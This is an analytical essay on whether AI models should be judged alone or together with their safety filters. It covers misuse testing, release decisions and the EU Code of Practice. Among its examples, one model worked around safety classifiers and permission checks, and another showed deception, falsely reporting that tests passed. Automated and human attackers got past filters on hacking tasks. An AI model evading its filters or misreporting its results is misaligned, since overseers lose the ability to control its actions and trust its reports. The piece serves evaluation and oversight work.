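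Models may also use context better than they did in 2024. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. It had only the current conversation to work from, so it would not have had this clue if the first suspicious request had come in a new chat.

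The two sides are largely answering different questions. If the harm depends on what a user intends, it is usually right to judge the model together with its filters, but a test of the model alone is hard to replace when the harm depends on what the model does unprompted.

### When a hidden tendency still matters

If a filter reliably blocks a model's insults, they matter little to a customer who uses only that product, but they still matter to anyone who uses the model without the filter. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run them without the developer's safeguards, and theft could have the same effect. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, although it did not think any state was making this a priority. According to Anthropic's *Introducing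 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November the company had also expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for authorised access to Mythos.

Developers' own staff are another such group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that known misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Internal use has its own monitors and blocking classifiers, but a model that acts over many steps may try to get around them. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the task a user had set. These and similar incidents made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs. A filter is poor protection when the tendency it hides is a tendency to get around filters.

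A tendency that a filter hides also matters when the filter errs. An automated attacker could get Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute got past Fable's safeguards for single questions within hours, but in the first few days could not reliably do so for long tasks. Theoretical work has also found limits to what any external filter can detect. The harm from an error depends on the model behind the filter. A Firefox request that gets past the filter is ten times as likely to produce a working attack with Mythos as with Opus.

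Some of the evidence about Fable's filter comes from tests on another model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could break a similar set of safeguards on Opus, and about 100,000 attempts produced only two successes, both on simpler tasks. The probe reads a particular model's internal activity, so the Opus and Fable versions are not identical, as Anthropic acknowledges. In the contest on Fable, none of 2,000 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15% for attempts of the same kind, and a patient attacker would presumably learn from each failure.

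The filter may change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results a snapshot from early June, because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. Narrowing a filter, for example to reduce false alarms, lets users see more of the generator's own behaviour. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A tendency can also outlast its filter if a developer trains another model on the answers that passed.

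Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed this in its app by changing the system prompt, but it still intends to correct the problem when training future models. This suggests that it doesn't consider hiding a tendency enough.

### Two decisions about what to release

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models for different reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters in September, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company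 had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

OpenAI's decision was about how the generator tends to behave, while Anthropic's was about whether the selector could stop people from misusing the generator's abilities. A better filter might have solved Anthropic's problem, since a classifier can often recognise a request for help with hacking from its subject. Deception is harder to filter because a false report that the tests passed looks just like a true one, so a filter would need a way to check whether they had passed. Even if a filter caught every lie to customers, the model would still lie to OpenAI's own engineers.

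OpenAI and Anthropic both test models and systems, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI judges models and Anthropic judges systems. A developer can also accept a model's alignment and still think its filters inadequate, as Anthropic apparently did. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low for the 5.2 models, which came out three weeks before the pause.

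Release decisions are also a form of selection. The public could use GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but not the version between them, so anyone who judges OpenAI's training methods from its released models sees only the ones it approved for release. If a company trained five versions and released the one with the best alignment score, that score would probably overstate the model's alignment a little, because of the same winner's curse that affects best-of-N.

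### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, asks for evidence about both the model and its safeguards. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and lists propensities among the possible sources of serious risk. Examples include misalignment with human intentions, discriminatory bias and harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals. Romero and colleagues cite the code among their reasons for measuring propensities as well as capabilities.

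The code also asks developers to test how well their safeguards work and how people might get around them. It generally asks them to give independent evaluators access to both the version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, so the evaluators could make a comparison that outsiders usually can't. Developers send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office but may publish only a summary, so regulators may have figures that are missing from a public system card.

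### Ordinary reporting or concealment

A company that sells a filtered product can honestly report how that product behaves, just as carmakers run crash tests with the seat belts fastened. Suppose a company finds no insults in 10,000 conversations with its filtered assistant. If it reports that result, it is describing the system accurately. But if it claims that the model itself has no tendency to insult people, when its staff have measured a rate of 5% without the filter, it is deceiving the public. The published figure is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the figure alone whether the company is being honest.

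Internal records could point to concealment if they showed that the company tested the model with and without its filter, and dropped the unfiltered results only after seeing that they were bad. If it had never run the unfiltered tests, or had decided beforehand to publish only results for the product, the omission would look more like a belief that it only had to report on the product. Investigators could also check whether evaluators met the same filter as customers by sending the same prompts through an ordinary customer's account. A chatbot whose filter was stricter for known evaluators would be similar to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran their full emission controls only when the software detected a test. A refusal to give outsiders the unfiltered model is weaker evidence of concealment, because the company may be worried about security.

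A developer can also change a filter after launch, and what it tells users about the change is further evidence. One of Fable 5's safeguards is meant to keep the model from speeding up development of rival frontier models. At launch, it was a different kind of safeguard from the other new ones. Two days later, Anthropic reported at the front of the system card that this safeguard now also switched to an Opus model. A company would be guilty of concealment if it changed a filter without telling anyone, knowing that users would credit or blame the model for the difference.
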